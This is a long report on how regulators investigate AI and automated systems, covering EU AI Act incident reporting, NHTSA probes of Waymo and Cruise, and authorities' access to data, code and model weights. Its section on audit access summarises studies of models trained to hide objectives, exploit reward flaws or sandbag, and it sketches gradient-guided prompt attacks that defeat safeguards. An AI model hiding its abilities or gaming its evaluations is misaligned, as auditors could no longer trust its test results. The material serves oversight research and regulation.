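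The logging duties take effect at the same time as the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page shows. The 2026 Regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and the site's *Article 73* page still lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. However, authorities probably can't enforce either article until the high-risk rules apply.

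### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the member state where it happened. It must report immediately after establishing that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets final deadlines for reporting, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

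| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission whether or not it has acted.

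Deployers must immediately report a serious incident to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authority. If a hospital can't reach the provider of its triage software, it must follow the reporting rules itself. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must also stop using the system.

After an incident, many software companies would try to repair the fault within hours, which could destroy the evidence. Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider might argue that an urgent repair isn't an "investigation", so an authority should ask it to preserve an exact copy of the system before anyone changes it.

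The duty also covers incidents that a system causes indirectly. If the triage software gives a patient low priority and he dies in the waiting room, the software may have caused the death even though a nurse made the final decision. But the provider is the first to judge whether it did, and has an interest in blaming the nurse. Breaches of fundamental rights are even harder to recognise, because one applicant's rejection rarely proves discrimination.

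Some incidents are reported under other laws. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law has its own reporting system. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that financial companies likewise report major computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, and would use the AI Act for incidents such as discriminatory loan decisions. An investigator may need both sets of reports to find everything that has gone wrong with a bank's credit-scoring system.

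In 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these rules and a reporting template. The draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers report incidents under a separate article.

The largest omission is the near miss. If a surgical robot moves the wrong way and a nurse stops it before it harms anyone, the provider does not have to report the event under Article 73. The provider's monitoring might record it, but the authority would have to ask for that data. Near misses are usually far more common than deaths, so they could reveal a fault much earlier.

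### How an American vehicle investigation works

NHTSA's investigations often begin with evidence from outside the manufacturer, such as drivers' complaints, police crash reports and videos published by journalists. Manufacturers must also send the agency regular data on deaths, injuries, consumer complaints and warranty claims.

In June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order added a reporting duty for driving software. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The companies it names must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

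The third amended version took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those in which someone dies, goes to hospital for treatment or is hit while walking or cycling, or in which an airbag inflates. Previously, they had to report within one day and send an update after ten. Operators of automated driving systems report less serious crashes once a month if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. The longer deadline should give companies time to write more accurate reports, but regulators will learn of crashes later.

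The order doesn't cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash. If a driverless car runs a red light and hits nothing, its operator doesn't have to report it under the order.

When complaints or reports suggest a pattern, NHTSA usually opens a preliminary evaluation. Its main legal power, 49 U.S.C. 30166, lets it inspect vehicles and records and require a manufacturer to produce documents and answer questions, under oath if necessary. In a typical information request, the agency asks how many vehicles have the part or software, what complaints and crashes the manufacturer knows of, what it has changed, and what it thinks the cause is. The last answer is particularly useful because it commits the manufacturer to an explanation that the agency can test.

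If the evidence still points to a defect, NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis, in which its staff may test vehicles and compare their failure rate with that of similar models. The agency can then ask for a recall and, if the manufacturer refuses, order one. Most manufacturers recall the vehicles before they are ordered to. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. If the repair doesn't seem to work, the agency can open a recall query to examine it.

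### Proving a defect without explaining it

In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia considered what the government must prove to establish a defect. Some wheels on GM pickup trucks from the early 1960s had broken. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, for example with heavy camper bodies.

The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. The government doesn't have to identify the fault in the engineering, metal or manufacturing. Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. A number is "significant" if it is more than trivial given circumstances such as the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. To get a recall, the government must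 also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

This approach is useful for software that has learned from data. The behaviour of a large neural network depends on millions or billions of parameters, and even its engineers may be unable to say why it made a particular mistake. If the law required an explanation, a company would benefit from having built a system that nobody understands. Under the *General Motors* test, the agency can instead show that the cars keep making the same mistake.

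The test is harder to apply to software than to a wheel. A broken wheel has clearly failed, but people may disagree about whether a car has failed when it brakes hard for a plastic bag. Traffic law settles some of these disputes. A company may also argue that each update creates a different product, so failures before and after an update should be counted separately. Few such arguments reach a judge, because manufacturers usually agree to a recall first, and it is uncertain how a court would treat them.

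A large number of complaints may not be enough either. In the 1980s the government sued GM, claiming that the rear wheels of its 1980 X-cars locked too early under braking. The government lost at trial in 1987 and on appeal the next year. The trial judge gave the drivers' complaints little weight, partly because publicity about the case could have prompted many of them. GM also had evidence that the cars did not have more skidding accidents than comparable models.

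### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that Waymo's driverless cars had driven past stopped school buses. The agency sent Waymo detailed questions in early December, and within days the company announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles.

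*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation from its recall filing. Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could therefore drive on because the software treated it as being in the way. Waymo had received 12 citations in less than two months, but said it knew of no collisions. It finished updating the software on 17 November, before it announced the recall.

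The violations continued, and Austin's school district had documented 19 by early December, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded another nine since May 2025.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

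The evidence in Austin came from cameras on the school buses, not from Waymo or NHTSA. None of the violations had caused a crash, so the Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report them. Waymo's cars carry many cameras and sensors, but the software would not normally log an error when it had classified driving on as correct. Finding such violations requires someone to compare what the car did with what the law required. The school district had the recordings, a reason to check them, and a routine for sending them to the police.

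The bus cameras could not show why a car had moved off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but can't order recalls, examined a violation on 12 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

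This cause differs from the one in the recall filing, and an update that stopped cars from acting to avoid holding up the bus would not have prevented this incident. If NHTSA had accepted Waymo's explanation and looked only for that fault, it might have left this incident out. But the agency groups incidents by what the cars did, as the *General Motors* test allows, so incidents with either cause are evidence against the remedy. The query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

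Under the AI Act, incidents like these would probably not count as serious if nobody was hurt. An EU authority would therefore have to hear about them from someone with their own footage, as the Austin school district had. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but few people who deal with an AI system have a record of what it does. A rejected applicant, for example, can't see her own score or anyone else's.

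### Cruise's incomplete report

A regulator that depends on a company's account can miss the most important part of an incident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres. Engineers later found that the software was designed to pull over after a side impact and had mistaken the collision for one.

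Senior Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company's report to NHTSA that day described the first impact but omitted the dragging, and so did its ten-day update. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff tried to show the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud. An outside law firm that investigated for Cruise said connection problems interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had first seen only the part of the video up to the initial stop, but Cruise disputed this.

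The consequences came from several authorities:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- California's Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA's settlement of September 2024 included a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of additional reporting.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

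These sums were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars. Losing the permits was far more serious because Cruise could no longer run its driverless taxi service in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The short deadline can't explain the omission, because Cruise had the facts before it sent the first report and then had ten days to correct it. A regulator would be safer asking for the raw video and sensor logs of any serious crash, from well before the impact until the vehicle's final stop. The AI Act's incident rules require the provider to report and investigate but do not expressly require it to attach the logs, so an EU authority will need to request them separately.

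### Why a count needs a measure of exposure

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's record by saying that its cars safely navigated thousands of school-bus encounters every week, as Blad reports. He was right to cite the number of encounters, because 23 violations in 1,000 encounters would be a much higher rate than 23 in a million. But his figure covered the whole country and the 23 violations came from one city, so the two figures can't be combined to give a violation rate.

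A made-up example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose a fleet commits 12 recorded violations in 4,000 encounters with school buses before an update, and 15 in 10,000 encounters after it:

- Before: 12 ÷ 4,000 = 3 violations per 1,000 encounters.
- After: 15 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 violations per 1,000 encounters.

Recorded violations rose from 12 to 15 after the update, but the rate halved from 3 to 1.5 per 1,000 encounters. If every bus had a camera before the update and only half did afterwards, the 15 violations come from the 5,000 encounters that a camera could have recorded. The rate is then still 3 per 1,000, and the update may have had no effect.

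Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March also needs to be checked against the number of school buses with working cameras that its cars met. Schools close for the summer, so the cars met few school buses for part of that time. The company may also have changed where its cars drive during school hours, as both districts had asked. If the cars still met thousands of buses with working cameras, the absence of citations is good evidence that the later changes worked.

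Differences in reporting can distort comparisons between companies. In NHTSA's first release of data under the Standing General Order, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warned that the figures were not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. Ranking manufacturers by these counts would penalise a company for detecting more of its crashes.

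The same problem will arise with AI systems. A provider that monitors its CV tool carefully will find more faults than one that waits for complaints. If an authority receives 40 reports from the first and none from the second, it should ask both companies how often customers used the tool, in which settings and on which versions, and how the company would have learned of a failure. Article 73 doesn't require the provider to include any of this in its report, though the logs should contain much of it.

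A rate also needs a baseline for comparison. In the January incident in Austin, the NTSB found that five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus. Human drivers break this rule too, which doesn't excuse Waymo's car, but a fair comparison would need their rate per encounter, measured from the same cameras.

Companies sometimes offer a model in place of such a comparison. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that according to its peer-reviewed model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Investigators could check the car's movements against video from a school surveillance camera and from Waymo. The 14 mph figure is an estimate that seems to assume the human driver would also have approached at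 17. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, when a careful driver might have gone more slowly.

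## Tests run by the authority, and access to data and source code

Authorities mostly get logs and incident reports through the company they are investigating. They can also test a product themselves, as market inspectors have long done with toys and phone chargers. For AI systems in the EU, their powers to do this come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which gives them general powers over many kinds of product, and Article 74 of the AI Act, which adds access to data and source code.

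Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* page, so authorities can already use the general powers to enforce the Act's prohibitions. For example, an authority could investigate a video-interview tool that it suspects of inferring applicants' emotions, because the Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. Authorities get the extra access to data and source code only for high-risk systems, so they will have little use for it before December 2027.

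### The general powers of market surveillance

Article 14 of the 2019 Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) lists the powers that every member state must give its market surveillance authorities. A state can let an authority use these powers directly, or require it to go through another public body or a court.

An authority can demand documents, technical specifications and data about a product's compliance and technical features, wherever the company stores them. It can also demand access to embedded software if it needs that access to assess compliance. It can ask which other products have the same technical characteristics, which would help if a company sells one scoring engine under several names.

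The authority can also enter and inspect business premises without notice. At a software company, inspectors could compare the test reports on the engineers' computers with those in the technical file, and look for abandoned test runs missing from the file.

The power to acquire samples under a cover identity is probably the most useful one for AI, because an inspector can sign up as an ordinary customer and test the version that customers get. The authority may also reverse-engineer its samples. This can mean taking a phone app's program apart, but if the system runs on the provider's servers, the inspector has to work out its rules by changing one input at a time. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities can inspect and take samples remotely.

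For software, it often makes sense for the authority to buy a sample before requesting documents, although the Regulation lists documents first. A provider that receives a request for documents could change the system the same day. An inspector who has already recorded the inputs, outputs, dates and version can still show what the system did before the request.

Several rules limit these powers. The authority must act proportionately and take due account of test reports from accredited assessment bodies. Before it orders a measure, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. It must also state the exact grounds for its decision, so a vague worry about bias would not be enough.

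### Data sets first, source code last

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out two further levels of access. At the first level, providers must give authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for the authority's task. They can provide this access remotely, with security safeguards.

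Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines training data as the data the developer uses to fit the model's learnable parameters. Validation data help the developer tune the remaining settings, and testing data provide an independent check of performance. An examiner needs all three sets to see whether they overlap, because overlap could inflate the test results.

An authority can get source code only by making a reasoned request, and only if two conditions are met. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A provider can't block access just by supplying poor documents, because the authority could then argue that they were insufficient.

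The first condition also limits access to source code to checks against the high-risk requirements. If an authority suspects that an ordinary image editor breaches the ban on intimate imagery, Article 74 doesn't entitle the authority to the code. The authority would have to rely on the general power to demand technical data and embedded software.

### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | What an examiner can find | What the examiner can miss |
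|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Harmful or unequal results on the inputs tested, and how often they occur | Faults with a rare trigger; the cause of a fault |
| Documentation and data sets | Groups missing from the data; prejudiced labels; test items that also appear in the training data | What the model learned from the data; data the provider left out |
| Source code | Faulty rules, filters and cut-offs; a test detector that a programmer wrote | Most of what a trained model does |
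| Weights, the parameters a model learned in training | Hidden abilities; inputs that defeat the safeguards; internal signals linked to a behaviour | Faults in the software around the model; anything the examiner lacks the skill or computers to find |

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), because a tester who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs will cause trouble and can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. This matters if the provider sells the same model elsewhere without the filter.

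A tester who has the model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, how each small change to a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, keep the changes that raise it most, and repeat until the safeguards fail. The tester can also train the model a little further to check for abilities it doesn't normally show.

Casper and colleagues also stress "outside-the-box" access, which covers data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. They conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because finding no problems means much less if the auditor saw only outputs.

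#### Later tests of the claim

Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier research and did not compare audits with different levels of access. Anthropic came closer to doing so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send prompts did not. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team had the limited access. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

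Other results are less favourable to white-box methods. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery. An AI agent investigating these models did best with tools that generated varied prompts and needed only the models' outputs, although some white-box tools also helped.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues tried to detect models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities. Tests on outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising at first but raised false alarms. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

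The result of an output test can depend heavily on how the test is designed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that instructing models to avoid bias seemed to work in simple hiring tests with CVs. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured women and Black candidates, and interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. An authority that tested only with short, artificial prompts could have missed this difference, but it could have found it by using realistic prompts, without access to the models' weights.

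These studies suggest that an authority looking for ordinary faults in a recruitment or credit-scoring tool will gain most from realistic tests and the provider's data. The case for access to the model's weights is stronger when the authority fears that the model is hiding an ability, or when a rare failure could be catastrophic.

### Source code without the weights

A language model's source code, written by programmers, describes its structure and how to train and run it. The model's answers depend largely on its weights, which it learns from data. Two copies of a CV-ranking tool can run the same code with different weights and rank the same applicants in opposite orders. An authority that received only the code would also need the weights to run the model.

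Article 74 mentions source code but not weights, and the Act doesn't define source code. Weights are also hard to describe as training data, because the Act defines training data as the data used to fit a system's parameters.

A provider's lawyer could argue that lawmakers left weights out on purpose. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, so lawmakers knew how to name them. It would also be odd if an authority had to exhaust its tests before seeing the code but could demand the weights, which may be worth far more, at any time.

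The authority's lawyer could answer that Article 74 expressly preserves the general powers when it grants access to data. The law firm CMS likewise describes the AI Act's powers as additional to those in the 2019 Regulation in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. On that view, an authority could still make proportionate demands for technical data and embedded software, which could include the weights.

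The authority's argument fits the purpose of the law better, since code without weights is often of little use for assessing a trained model. But the text gives a provider enough support to contest a demand, and the courts can't settle how Article 74 works for high-risk systems until the rules for those systems apply. An authority could avoid much of the dispute by asking to run its tests on the provider's computers, under supervision, without taking a copy of the weights.

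### From a complaint to a request for code

Suppose the applicant from the previous section, who scored 54 when the cut-off was 60, complains to the market surveillance authority in March 2028 that the CV tool lowered her score because of a career break. The provider launched the tool in January 2028, so the high-risk rules apply to it.

#### Paired test applications

The authority buys an account under a cover identity, as a small company hiring nurses. It uploads 500 pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one of each pair has an 18-month break. Using invented CVs and its own account avoids intruding on real applicants' privacy or wasting a real employer's time. The authority spreads the uploads over two weeks so the provider doesn't notice a large batch of near-identical CVs. It also submits some CVs twice, to see how much the scores vary by chance.

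In 456 pairs, both CVs reach the pass mark of 60 or both fail. In 38 pairs, only the CV without the break passes, and in 6 pairs only the CV with the break does. If the break made no difference, the 44 pairs with different results should split about evenly. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 38 to 6 would then be less than one in a million.

The break pushed 38 of 500 applicants, or 7.6%, below the cut-off, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6% to 10.3%. The provider's technical file gives 1.1%, with a limit of 2%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, but the two tests may have used different kinds of CV.

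#### The data request

The authority now asks for the technical file, the provider's 1,000 test pairs and the raw scores. It notices that every CV in the provider's test lists employment dates in a separate column. The authority's CVs, like the applicant's, give the dates within sentences. The software is supposed to delete dates before passing the CV to the model, so it may be missing dates within sentences.

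The authority can check this without the code. It moves the dates in its own CVs into a column, runs the test again and finds that the difference almost disappears. That is strong evidence about the cause, although the new layout might have affected the scores in some other way.

The provider replies that its software deletes every date and that the model gives higher scores to well-organised CVs. The authority could resolve this from the logs if they contained the text the model received, but this provider logs only the original CV and the score.

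#### The reasoned request

The authority then asks for the part of the code that deletes dates. In its request, it names the requirements on accuracy and risk management, lists the tests and documents it has already used, and explains why they aren't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. Because it asks for only that part of the code, the provider will find it harder to call the request disproportionate.

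The code shows that the software recognises dates only in a column. Source code reveals this kind of fault well because a programmer wrote the rule. If the software had deleted every date correctly, the fault would probably be in the model, which might have learned to prefer applicants with more jobs. The source code would then show only that the text goes into the model and a score comes out. The authority would need to ask for a way to send edited text directly to the model, changing one feature at a time. The weights would be harder to get because another company supplies the model.

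The authority doesn't have to find the cause before it acts. The 2019 Regulation lets it require corrective action when a product fails to meet legal requirements, much as American vehicle regulators can prove a defect from repeated failures. But knowing the cause helps the authority judge whether a fix works. If the provider lowered the cut-off from 60 to 55, more applicants would get through, but the tool would still penalise career breaks.

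### Tests at the request of a fundamental-rights body

Since the 2026 amendments, an equality body that wants to know whether the CV tool discriminates has had to request documents through the market surveillance authority. Under the original wording, it could demand them directly from the provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and only had to tell the authority. The *Article 77* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows both versions.

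The new route could save a provider from answering the same questions twice, but it also makes the equality body dependent on an authority that may be short of staff or less interested in discrimination. According to the recitals, bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly, so an equality body with strong national powers might do better to use those.

The amendments left the right to request a test unchanged. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law, the body can send the authority a reasoned request to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked.

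This cooperation should improve the test, because an equality body may know from past cases that employers often reject people returning from parental leave, while the authority can buy the account and demand the data. But "reasonable time" is not a fixed deadline, and a rejected applicant may have only a few months to bring a discrimination claim under national law.

### The AI Office's inspections

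The AI Office supervises some AI systems, such as a chatbot sold by the company that developed the underlying model. Over these systems, it has the general powers of a market surveillance authority and some of its own. Separate rules give it powers to investigate the models themselves.

The Office can request information informally or by a formal decision. A company doesn't have to answer an informal request, but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. After a formal decision, it can also be fined for an incomplete answer. If it doesn't reply to a formal decision, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

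During an inspection, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data and records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a court's permission if national law requires it. The court can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but can't decide whether the inspection is necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law, where investigators make surprise visits to find evidence that companies want to hide.

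The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, so a visit may reveal little if the company's engineers and servers are in California. Remote inspection will often be more useful. The Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works, and can appoint outside experts to help.

The wording of that order gives the Office a better argument for examining weights than a national authority has, because a system clearly includes its model. But under the recitals, the Office should not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. To get a high-risk system's source code, it would probably still have to show that the code was necessary and that other evidence was not enough.

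### Laboratories and staff

National authorities need people who can design such tests and interpret the results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act requires them to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. The requirement doesn't guarantee that they will, and many states were late even in naming their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study made a week before the August 2025 deadline, found that states with plans usually intended to divide market surveillance among several bodies.

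The law firm's title refers to around 2,000 authorities across the EU, so the work could be spread widely. Many of them already supervise particular products, so inspectors of medical devices or lifts will have to deal with the AI in those products. These inspectors know how the products can hurt people, which a machine-learning engineer may not, but they are unlikely to have built a paired test or searched a training set for duplicates.

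The same officials may also have other AI work. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) points out that member states must promote innovation and guide companies through the Act while supervising them and enforcing the rules. Each state must also provide access to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision before sale. Ahern describes sandboxes as resource-intensive, so they may compete with market surveillance for the few people who understand the technology.

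According to the European Commission's *Article 84* page, the Commission must designate at least one Union AI testing support structure to test systems for authorities, develop new methods and give independent advice. The aim, according to the Commission's *Recital 152* page, is to strengthen the member states' own capacity. Article 84 sets no deadline for the designation.

The EU has called for proposals for a pilot project meant to prepare for these facilities. According to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the call, now closed, asked for a validated set of testing procedures and tools, training material for authorities, and recommendations for permanent facilities. Common procedures would be useful even to an authority with good engineers, because without them a provider could face different bias tests in different countries.

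Authorities can also ask the Act's scientific panel for help (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI Act enforcement with new expert bodies*, or about one for every 33 authorities counted by CMS. It must also advise on general-purpose models, and member states may have to pay for its help.

A small authority could do much of the testing in the hiring example. It would need a customer account, 1,000 invented CVs, someone who understands recruitment and someone who understands statistics. Testing the weights of a large language model would require expensive computers and specialists whom AI companies can pay far more than an authority can. Under the 2019 Regulation, member states may let their authorities reclaim testing costs from a company whose product breaks the rules, but the authority has to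 pay for the tests first and gets nothing back if the product passes.

An authority without its own laboratory can use evidence that an authority in another member state has collected, with no further formalities. If only another state's authority can enforce access to the information it needs, it can send a reasoned request to that authority, which must normally answer within 30 days. If one authority formally decides that a product breaks the rules, the others must presume that it does, unless one of them has concluded otherwise from its own investigation. A careful paired test in one country could therefore lead to action against the same CV tool across the EU.

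## Information requests and evaluations for general-purpose models

The CV tool in the earlier examples runs on another company's language model. A national authority can investigate the tool, but only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules for the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, an authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because, despite every appropriate effort, it lacks information about the model. The Office must supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

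National authorities will have little use for this route before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The European Commission's powers over model providers have applied since 2 August 2026, and it began using them that month. According to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25-operation threshold for systemic risk.

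### From a request to a fine

The Commission prefers to start with talks. On its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its first choice, and says it may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. The formal powers have four stages:

1. **Information request.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a model provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, what it wants, the deadline and the possible fines.
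2. **Evaluation.** The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model, after consulting the board of member state representatives. Either the information from its requests is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level.
3. **Measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that commitment binding.
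4. **Fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101* page shows that the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the rules.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused all 3,000 test requests for help with breaking into computer networks. If the Commission only doubts that the developer met its testing duties, it has to request the records first, and can evaluate the model if the records are insufficient to assess compliance. If it is investigating whether the model could enable attacks across the EU, it can evaluate the model without requesting the records first. The Act specifically mentions a formal alert from the scientific panel as a reason for this second kind of evaluation, but doesn't require one.

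Under Article 93, the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it may need an evaluation even if the company's answers are alarming. Requiring a model's withdrawal is not subject to this condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because it is the more drastic step.

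*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, also lets the European Commission act faster in emergencies. Where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, so a provider might argue that the Regulation goes beyond the powers the Act gives the Commission.

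Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, give the Commission no right to enter a company's premises and no express power to order the company to keep data. It has both powers over the AI systems it supervises, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. A company that develops a model and sells a chatbot based on it falls under both sets of rules, so the Commission could inspect its premises if it suspected a breach involving the chatbot. It could not use this power against a company that only supplies models to others.

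### What providers report under the Code of Practice

Much of the evidence reaches the AI Office without a formal request. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). The safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, calls for three kinds of document from signatories.

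The first is a framework that explains how the company finds, measures and reduces systemic risks, and when it considers them acceptable. It resembles the frameworks California's SB 53 requires, but the company must give it to a regulator that can also test the model.

The second is a report on each model, which the company must normally send by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the company decided to release it. It must also include any reports from independent outside evaluators. A company that used none must explain why, for example that the model is similarly safe to one that others have already examined, or that nobody suitable was available.

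For each relevant evaluation, the model report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. These let an official see what the test was like and whether the scoring was sensible, but five are too few to show how often the model fails. If 1% of the answers were harmful, a sample of five would have a 95% chance of containing none of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should for any result that a release decision depended on.

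The third kind of document is a report on a serious incident. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | First report after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
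| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It should describe the chain of events, the cause, and any connected pattern it has found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The request for near-miss data goes further than the high-risk rules, but it covers only near misses connected with a serious incident.

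A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way. The AI Office will then have less material in a standard format to compare, and will probably have to make formal requests more often.

The Office can also learn of problems from companies that build products on a model. These companies can complain about the model's provider under Article 89 of the Act. According to a legal article on Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office a reason to request information. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

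### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of requests in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

One set of questions, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models and buildings, including how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how their models are used after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

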